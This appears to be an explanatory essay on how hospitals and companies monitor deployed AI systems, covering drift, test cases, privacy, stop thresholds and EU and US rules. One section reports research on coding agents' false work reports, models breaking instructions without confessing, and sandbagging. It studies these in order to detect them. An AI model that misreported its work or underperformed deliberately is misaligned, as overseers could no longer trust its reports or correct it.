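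Another part of the system looked for unusual images. It flagged 78 of 898 X-rays, and 90% of those had a quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. But the method set its threshold to flag roughly the most unusual tenth of the images, so it would flag a similar number even if they were all good. To detect drift, the monitor would have to fix the threshold using earlier images and watch whether the share of new images above it changes.

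Some drift alarms are correct but unimportant. After Clalit noticed the effect of its new test kit, it reran its hospitalisation model with and without a correction for the kit. Even after 18 months, the kit would have shifted predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients. If drift alarms included this kind of estimate, the monitor could deal first with changes that affect decisions. The log keeps the inputs needed to make the estimate.

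The system can also track drift in the decision-makers' behavior. At one of the two sites in the FAMOS test, the fitted rate at which readers agreed with the AI rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. Luis and colleagues point out that without knowing the right answers, they cannot tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the tool or had stopped checking it. The site had only four readers, and no individual reader's chart crossed its alarm limit.

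**Live test cases.** A monitor can test the live system every day by entering an invented patient who should trigger an alert and checking that the alert appears. This tests the whole path, including parts that no other check covers. With rule-based software, false alarms from this test should be rare, because the same input should always give the same output. A language model's answers vary, so the monitor has to repeat each test and set a pass rate.

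The test has to follow the same path as a real case. A long-standing test patient in Boston would still have had amiodarone's old code, so the thyroid alert would have kept firing for that patient. To catch the fault, each test would have had to enter a new prescription from the current drug list. Tests also have to be frequent to catch intermittent faults. Claude's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, so one test request a day would have taken an average of 125 days to encounter it, and one an hour about five days. Even then, the test would have revealed the fault only if the answer was noticeably worse.

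Invented patients also create risks. Staff might act on them, or their data might distort the hospital's statistics. The software should label them clearly, keep their orders away from the pharmacy and exclude them from reports.

### What a language model reports about itself

Language models' descriptions of their own work are often wrong, though a monitor with millions of transcripts may be tempted to rely on them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that coding agents gave developers after real tasks. In 37% of them, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the version that had passed the health check was an older one that was still running.

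Systematically comparing an agent's claims with its log catches more of these unfaithful claims than simply asking a model to find them. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to check each claim against the log of what the agent did. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given the same logs and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector works only if the log is complete and the agent can't alter it.

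Asking a model how it would behave in general is even less useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did and found almost no correlation (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. The models seemed to be describing a typical AI system rather than themselves. A monitor who wants to know how often a model gets around restrictions should therefore count cases in the log.

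A model may not be able to list the rules it follows. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its average score for listing those rules fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of five. The monitor should get the list of rules from the developer.

**Confessions.** OpenAI has tried to train models to report their own failures. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), it describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model it has since replaced, that produces a second output on request after its answer. This *confession* lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

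During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. The model being trained can therefore earn one reward for a misleading answer and another for admitting that the answer was misleading. In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the lengths right, but it reported in its confession that it had failed to follow the instruction.

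OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of all answers. The share of failures it left unreported depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about one in 11 if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, but nearly half if it misbehaved in only a tenth of them.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports results from five tests of *hallucination*, which is when a model states something false as fact. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of answers, hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, and wrongly admitted to hallucinating in 11%. So it failed to admit about 7% of its hallucinations and wrongly admitted to hallucinating in about 20% of the answers that had none. These two rates are approximate because the published percentages add up to only about 95%.

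Those false confessions could be a serious problem for a monitor. If one answer in 100 contained a hallucination and the other rates stayed the same, only about one confession in 23 would refer to an actual hallucination. Results may be better on ordinary tasks, since these tests were meant to be difficult. A monitor could still use confessions to decide which transcripts to examine first, or compare confession rates before and after an update.

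A sincere mistake is harder to catch with a confession, because the misunderstanding that caused the wrong answer can also affect the confession. For example, a model that reads a glucose value in the wrong units and recommends treatment accordingly can honestly report that it followed its instructions. OpenAI says that nearly all the failures that confessions missed came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or errors the model had not recognised. Confessions therefore work best for catching deliberate shortcuts, and the monitor still needs the log and the test cases to find misunderstandings.

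In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that training made the model more likely to report misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, though mostly in borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. In many tests, an automated monitor did worse with confessions than with the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes out before answering, although confessions helped in some cases. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly without revealing problems that nobody knew to ask about.

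### Privacy, and what the monitor alone should see

A complete log is also a detailed record of patients' illnesses and clinicians' decisions. MedLog can reduce the privacy risk by storing pointers to patient data instead of copies, limiting access by role and sharing only anonymous summaries between hospitals. Developers also worry that someone with enough logged inputs and outputs could try to imitate a commercial model. The log covers only approved tools, so it would not record a doctor's use of a chatbot on a personal phone.

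Deleting records protects privacy but can destroy the evidence of a slow fault. The FAMOS software kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days. Researchers extracted the data from one site too late, so they could not check that site's images or AI outputs for drift. A hospital could delete detailed records after some months and keep daily counts for much longer. One count per day for each of 201 alerts would be only about 73,000 numbers a year. But the monitor could then group old cases only in ways that somebody had planned for. If the counts were not separated by laboratory, nobody could later find a fault that affected only one laboratory. Counts for very small groups can also identify individuals.

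Another way to limit the log is to keep full details only for cases that look risky. *A global log for medical AI* acknowledges that this biases the log towards cases that people already recognise as unusual. Such a log would leave out many jointly missed failures. A hospital that keeps only some records should therefore include a random sample of the apparently normal ones.

There are good reasons for the monitor to see some things that the decision-maker cannot. A doctor doesn't need to read other patients' records, and few doctors would have time to study a model's internal calculations. MedLog therefore keeps internal artefacts for technical staff separate from outputs for clinicians and patients. A company may also have to hide some details of how it detects misuse, because users could exploit them.

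Information that would change a decision about the current case should also go to the decision-maker. In Bern, a low score on its own could reassure a doctor, although the log contained the age of the last lactate test. The monitor might discover the pattern months later, but only the doctor could order a new test for that patient. So a score based on a 22-hour-old result should come with a note of the result's age. Likewise, if a confession identifies a specific failure that software can confirm, such as a sentence with the wrong number of words, the user should learn of it before relying on the answer.

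## What the two parties must tell each other, and what rules require

Even when an AI system informs both the decision-maker and the system monitor well, they may miss a fault because some of the evidence never passes through the system. In the laboratory example, the monitor never learned that the units had changed, and the clinicians didn't know that the model ignores units.

### What each side needs to hear

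The cases so far suggest five kinds of message.

| Message | Sender | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment, tests or units | Decision side | The Mayo Clinic's artery-tracing algorithm failed for months on scans from a new type of CT scanner |
| A change in practice or patients | Decision side | Mayo's technical staff found no error in an isolation alert that nurses were dismissing, probably because of a new masking policy |
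| A new version or setting | Technical side | Citigroup's traders did not know that an update had put price limits on their own trades |
| A known weakness | Technical side | Doctors in Bern could mistake a falling risk score for improvement when the blood test was just old |
| What became of a report | Technical side | Meta's reviewers restored the police cartoon 210 times while it stayed in the matching bank |

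Clinicians can't pass on every change, and most changes don't affect the software. To help them recognize the ones that do, the technical side must first give them a short list of the model's inputs, with the units and source department for each. The clinicians in the laboratory example had no such list, so the notice about units seemed irrelevant to the AI system.

People other than clinicians can also notify the monitor of changes. The laboratory already writes to clinicians when it changes a test, and could easily add the monitor to its mailing list. The people who maintain drug lists could do the same. Such a notice might have kept the thyroid alert in Boston and the enoxaparin alert in Oregon working. Both malfunctioned after someone changed a drug entry.

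A warning from the technical side needs to identify the affected cases and what to do about them, for example "Ignore the risk score for patients tested at the Elm Street laboratory since 3 March".

Replies to reports matter because people may stop reporting if nothing seems to happen. In the laboratory example, the AI system makes 120 errors a month on the affected cases. Suppose clinicians notice 12 of these and report one in ten of those. The monitor then gets about one report a month, which looks like an isolated mistake. If replies persuaded clinicians to report three in ten, the monitor would get three or four a month, all about the same laboratory. The size of that effect is a guess, but replying takes little time, since a reply can be as short as "fixed", "known, no fix planned" or "could not reproduce".

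### Two messages and one review

In the laboratory example, two messages could each have exposed the fault:

- From the laboratory to the monitor: "From 3 March we will report glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre."
- From the monitor to the clinicians and the laboratory: "The model reads glucose as a plain number and assumes milligrams per decilitre."

Sending both messages gives the hospital two chances. If each message independently has a 70% chance of reaching somebody who understands its significance, both fail only 9% of the time.

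Either message should lead to a joint review. If the laboratory gives notice before the change, the monitor can convert some old results to the new units, run them through a test copy of the model and find the fault before it affects a patient. If the notice comes late, the review has to use real cases:

1. The monitor finds the 20 most recent cases from that laboratory since the change. At 200 cases a month, 20 arrive in about three days.
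2. A clinician compares each output with the patient's record and decides whether it was wrong.
3. The monitor reruns the cases with the glucose values converted back, to see whether the units explain the errors.
4. If six or more of the 20 outputs were wrong, the owner of the system pauses it for that laboratory's patients.

The *stop threshold* of six errors in 20 cases distinguishes the fault from normal operation well. At the usual error rate of 10%, a review would reach the threshold by chance about once in 90 times. If the fault raises the error rate to 60%, a review would reach it more than 99% of the time. If the hospital pauses the system after four days, the fault will have caused about 13 extra errors, compared with about 600 over six months.

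The parties should agree on the threshold before they look at the cases. Otherwise a team that has spent a year installing the system may find reasons why seven errors out of 20 are acceptable. The right threshold also depends on how much harm an error could do. If the software can miss a brain bleed, a hospital might pause it after two serious errors and accept more unnecessary pauses. Pausing has a downside, since the system presumably helps some patients, but here it would affect only 2% of them. Their doctors would see "no AI result" and judge the case unaided.

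The *owner* is one named person who must decide whether to pause the system and is accountable for that decision. Both parties should be able to request a pause, but if both are equally responsible for ordering one, each may wait for the other, as in the hiring exercise. The owner can stop the harm without understanding the cause of the fault, but Knight Capital's technology staff had no guidance telling them this. The owner also needs a deputy. The flu vaccine alert in Oregon stayed off because one analyst was on leave, and Citigroup's alerts went to a covering desk that did not act on them.

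Some changes will go unreported, so the parties also need regular reviews. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* recommends monthly or quarterly sessions at which data scientists, clinicians and ethics experts interpret the monitoring reports. Given the hidden-profile experiments, each party should write down what has changed on its side before the discussion. Asking "What is new on the wards, in the laboratories and in the equipment?" is more likely to reveal the change of units than asking "Does anyone have any concerns?"

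The same paper gives two example thresholds for an automatic alert. One is a difference of more than 10% in accuracy between subgroups. The other is a *population stability index* (PSI) above 0.25. To calculate the PSI, the monitor sorts an input's values into bins and compares the share in each bin now with its earlier share:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

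In the laboratory example, suppose that every case includes a glucose value and the monitor uses ten bins that each held 10% of the old values. After the change, all results from that laboratory fall into the lowest bin, whose share rises from 10% to 11.8%, while the other bins fall to 9.8% each. The PSI is about 0.003, far below the threshold. If the monitor calculates the PSI for that laboratory alone, the lowest bin rises from 10% to 100% and contributes about 2.1, more than eight times the threshold. The accuracy threshold would likewise detect the fault only if the monitor treated laboratories as subgroups.

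Researchers have not settled which thresholds work best. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists which metrics should trigger action as one of the questions future studies need to answer.

### Stanford's framework

Stanford Health Care in California has put much of this into practice. Each of its monitoring plans specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if a measure changes, and what that person should do (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*). The plans cover whether the system is running properly (*integrity*), is still accurate (*performance*), and still benefits clinicians and patients (*impact*).

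The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes another way to share ownership. Some organisations make an IT professional, a data scientist and a clinical lead jointly responsible for each model. The table matches these owners to Stanford's three areas, though Stanford may assign the work differently.

| Area | What it covers | Likely owner | An earlier case that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
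| Integrity | Uptime, software errors, side effects of changes in other IT systems | IT professional | The drug code that silenced Boston's thyroid alert |
| Performance | Accuracy as care and input data change | Data scientist | The Pennsylvania model that flagged fewer patients during the pandemic |
| Impact | Benefit to clinicians and patients | Clinical lead | The Mayo isolation alert that went to the wrong staff |

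According to OwnYourAI, a company that summarises the Stanford paper, Stanford had monitoring plans for 12 active systems. One uses a language model to screen hospital patients for hospice care. After its pilot, staff reviewed its integrity, performance and impact, then approved wider use. The company also reports that monitoring led Stanford to change workflows, retrain models and retire underperforming tools. Censinet, a vendor, describes another Stanford tool that predicts which laboratory tests will be of little value. Staff track how often clinicians accept or override its alerts, and collect clinicians' comments, which can explain why.

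Dividing oversight into three areas can still leave gaps. The change of units is an integrity problem because it is a side effect of a change in another system, and also a performance problem because it changes the input data. The IT professional might see that every message from the laboratory arrived and consider the system healthy, while the data scientist might attribute a one-point rise in errors to chance. One of the owners therefore needs the authority to call the others together and to pause the system.

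A case from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement shows what the clinical side can add to a review. A model predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The data scientists found that its AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for the sepsis models, was above the standard threshold. The oversight committee then asked how often the model's high-risk flags were right, and most were wrong. The data scientists had calculated the AUC correctly, and the model ranked patients fairly well, but a care team that gets ten alerts and sees only one or two of those patients return will soon ignore the model.

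Stanford's framework is a good template, but the paper's published summary does not compare Stanford with a hospital that has no such framework, so it is unclear how many more faults the framework catches. Stanford also has unusual resources. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may be too costly for poorer health systems, and that departments can disagree about what counts as success. If three people each spent an hour a month on each of 12 systems, the meetings alone would take 36 staff hours a month. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* warns that hospitals that treat monitoring as general IT overhead may not notice that it takes staff away from other services.

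### How common are such arrangements?

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

The article's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" when software goes live is stronger than its evidence supports. Researchers often publish soon after launch and may not describe what happens later, so some of these hospitals may have had arrangements that nobody wrote up. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 were a random sample of hospitals and reported everything, the true share with a formal mechanism could be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Some hospitals, including the Mayo Clinic and Stanford, do have one. Still, the finding fits the earlier evidence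 of weak monitoring and suggests that hospitals consult clinicians mainly when they build or buy a system.

A hospital without an internal channel can still report errors to an outside body. Since 1972, ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology. In 2026 it expanded the network to cover errors and near misses involving AI. Its experts investigate each report and send their findings to whoever submitted it. If they identify a hazard, they also inform manufacturers, other healthcare providers and regulators.

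Pooling reports can reveal a pattern that no single hospital could see. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same tool, and staff in each recognise one unusual error a year. If one in 20 hospitals reports its error, ECRI gets ten reports about the same product. But pooled reports won't show a hospital that its own laboratory has changed its units, and they depend on somebody recognising an error. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Another 35% were unsure whether they had encountered a wrong output. The respondents may not represent hospitals in general, but if so many of them are unsure, a reporting network will probably miss many errors.

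### One person, two people or a go-between

Having one person both make the decisions and monitor the system may prevent communication failures, but one person rarely has the time and expertise for both jobs, and may have conflicting duties, as in the example of the HR manager. A clinician who also monitored the system would get the laboratory's notice and could check the logs the same day. In a small clinic, this may be the only affordable option.

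Merging the two jobs also removes the second chance to catch a fault, because one person's wrong assumption can affect both checks. In the worst case, the share of faults missed in the earlier calculation would rise from 12% to 30%, the doctor's own miss rate.

A go-between keeps the roles separate and gives someone the job of connecting them. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used nurses in a similar way with Sepsis Watch, a machine learning tool that estimates the risk of sepsis in emergency department patients. A rapid response nurse monitored the tool, looked at the records of high-risk patients and phoned the emergency doctor. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins describe how much the tool depended on the nurses' skill in communicating with doctors, a skill that the formal design had largely overlooked.

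The nurses linked the tool to the doctors but did not link the doctors to a technical team. Yet after 50 calls, a nurse in that position may know that doctors keep rejecting the warning for the same kind of patient, and why. Neither the doctor nor the monitor can easily see this, because the doctor knows about one patient and the log may show only that the doctor gave no treatment. If the nurse records the doctors' reasons, the monitor gets much better evidence than an override rate. However, the nurse is unlikely to notice patients the tool misses, because they never lead to a call.

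A go-between who only relays messages can also lose them. If a clinician passes on 80% of important changes to a nurse, and the nurse passes on 80% of those to the monitor, only 64% reach the monitor. A go-between is therefore most useful if they also examine both kinds of evidence, and the clinician and the monitor should still be able to contact each other directly.

Gaube and colleagues suggest a lighter version, in which a compliance officer monitors communication between frontline operators and developers. The officer would not need to understand sepsis or statistics to notice that 14 reports had gone unanswered for a month. Such monitoring would catch lost messages, but it would miss cases where nobody thought to send one.

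For most large organisations, the best arrangement is probably to keep the two roles independent while they look for faults and bring them together to interpret what they find. The clinician should judge a case before seeing the monitor's theory, and the monitor should record suspicious patterns before hearing the clinicians' complaints. Working separately also produces the separate lists needed for capture-recapture. The argument for a go-between is stronger where calls are urgent or where clinicians and engineers work for different organisations. This reasoning draws on cases and experiments about other kinds of teams, so direct comparisons of the three arrangements would be more convincing.

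### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Its main rules on oversight and monitoring apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and software that evaluates job applicants.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to oversee it |
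| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and report risks and serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, including data from deployers |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days |

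*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of these duties. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as interview scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as head-CT software, the date is 2 August 2028.

Articles 72 and 73 kept their original date of 2 August 2026, because duties that the amendments do not address keep their original dates, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. But the amendments postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the two articles will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

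Many older systems may never come under these rules. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital that buys head-CT software in 2027 could therefore use it indefinitely without these duties, as long as the software's design never changes significantly.

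Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the messages needed when oversight is split. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and must suspend its use. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will receive serious incident reports from providers under its exclusive supervision, such as companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

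These duties apply to the hospital as a whole, which is a weakness when the knowledge is split between people within it. In the laboratory example, the hospital has every fact it needs to recognise the risk, but neither the clinicians nor the monitor has enough reason to suspend the system. Article 26 does not require them to talk to each other, and it lets deployers organise their own resources and activities. It does require deployers to ensure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative. That might cover the glucose values, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the monitor about new units.

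Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would be long enough to investigate the laboratory's change of units if somebody noticed it soon, but too short for a slow fault such as the one in Boston's thyroid alert. By the time that fault was discovered, a six-month log would have contained no normal period for comparison.

The amended Act is more explicit about communication between companies. If another company takes over as provider, for example by substantially changing a system, the original provider must inform it of known limitations and failure modes where relevant. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that providers and deployers specify in procurement and governance agreements who monitors what. Without such agreements, each may have only part of the evidence. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes developers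 tracking drift while the organisations that use a product track its safety in clinical work, and warns that data silos can limit monitoring across the two groups.

### American rules for banks and health records

US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) encourages several practices that are needed when oversight is split. Model users should give feedback to developers, and banks should make clear who is responsible for development, validation and monitoring. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned.

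The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a problem, the independence to be objective, and the influence to get it fixed. These requirements resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer. A monitor who can only email a busy trading desk may have the expertise and independence but lack the influence.

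However, the guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that follows fixed rules without an underlying statistical, economic or financial theory, so it probably would not have covered Knight Capital's router even if Knight had been a bank.

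For health records, the main US rule concerns what developers disclose to users. ONC (2024), the federal office for health information technology, revised its certification requirements for decision-support tools in a rule known as HTI-1. Developers of certified record systems must provide information about the predictive tools, including AI, that they supply as part of those systems. This information, often called a *model card*, is meant to show hospitals how a tool was developed, trained and validated. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified technology, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

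The government has since proposed removing the model card requirement. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary of the proposed rule called HTI-5, presents this as part of a wider effort to reduce costs for developers and healthcare providers. The law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ASTP/ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advised developers to keep existing disclosures while the rule was a proposal.

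The argument about clinical benefit is partly right. In most of the experiments described earlier, extra information did not help people reject wrong advice, and a doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to open a long technical document. But a system monitor has more use for the information. If a model card listed glucose in milligrams per decilitre, the monitor would know which laboratory notices to look out for. If the requirement disappears, hospitals can still ask for this information in their contracts, though small hospitals may have little power to insist on it.

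A model card describes only what the developer knows about the tool, so it can't include a scanner that the hospital installed last month. The duty to provide a model card doesn't cover tools that hospitals build themselves or buy separately from their record system.

### What none of these rules requires

The rules mostly govern communication between a company and its customers, or between either of them and a regulator. They contain much less about communication between two people who oversee the same system.

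| Information | What the rules cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| New units, tests, equipment or practices | EU deployers must ensure that input data under their control are suitable | Notice to the monitor before the change |
| Faults found in local use | EU deployers must tell the provider about risks and serious incidents | A warning to each decision-maker whose cases are affected |
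| What happened to a report | Nothing specific | A reply to the person who sent it |
| Overrides and near misses | EU providers must collect relevant performance data | The decision-maker's reason for each override |
| Alerts that never fired | EU deployers must keep existing logs | A count of the alerts that should have fired |
| When to stop | EU deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk | A numerical threshold and one named person who must act on it |

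Other laws and professional standards, including those for medical devices and laboratories, may fill some of these gaps. A general law that covered all of them would also be hard to write. A rule requiring every hospital department to report every change to every monitor would produce far more messages than anybody could read, and a threshold that suits a brain-bleed detector would make no sense for software that predicts missed appointments.

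Organisations can set most of these requirements themselves. A hospital could refuse to switch on an AI system until its owner had signed a single page listing the model's inputs and their units, who must report changes to them, the deadline for answering reports, the stop threshold and a deputy's name. If the monitor works for a supplier, the hospital could put the same page in the contract and add a minimum notice period for new versions.
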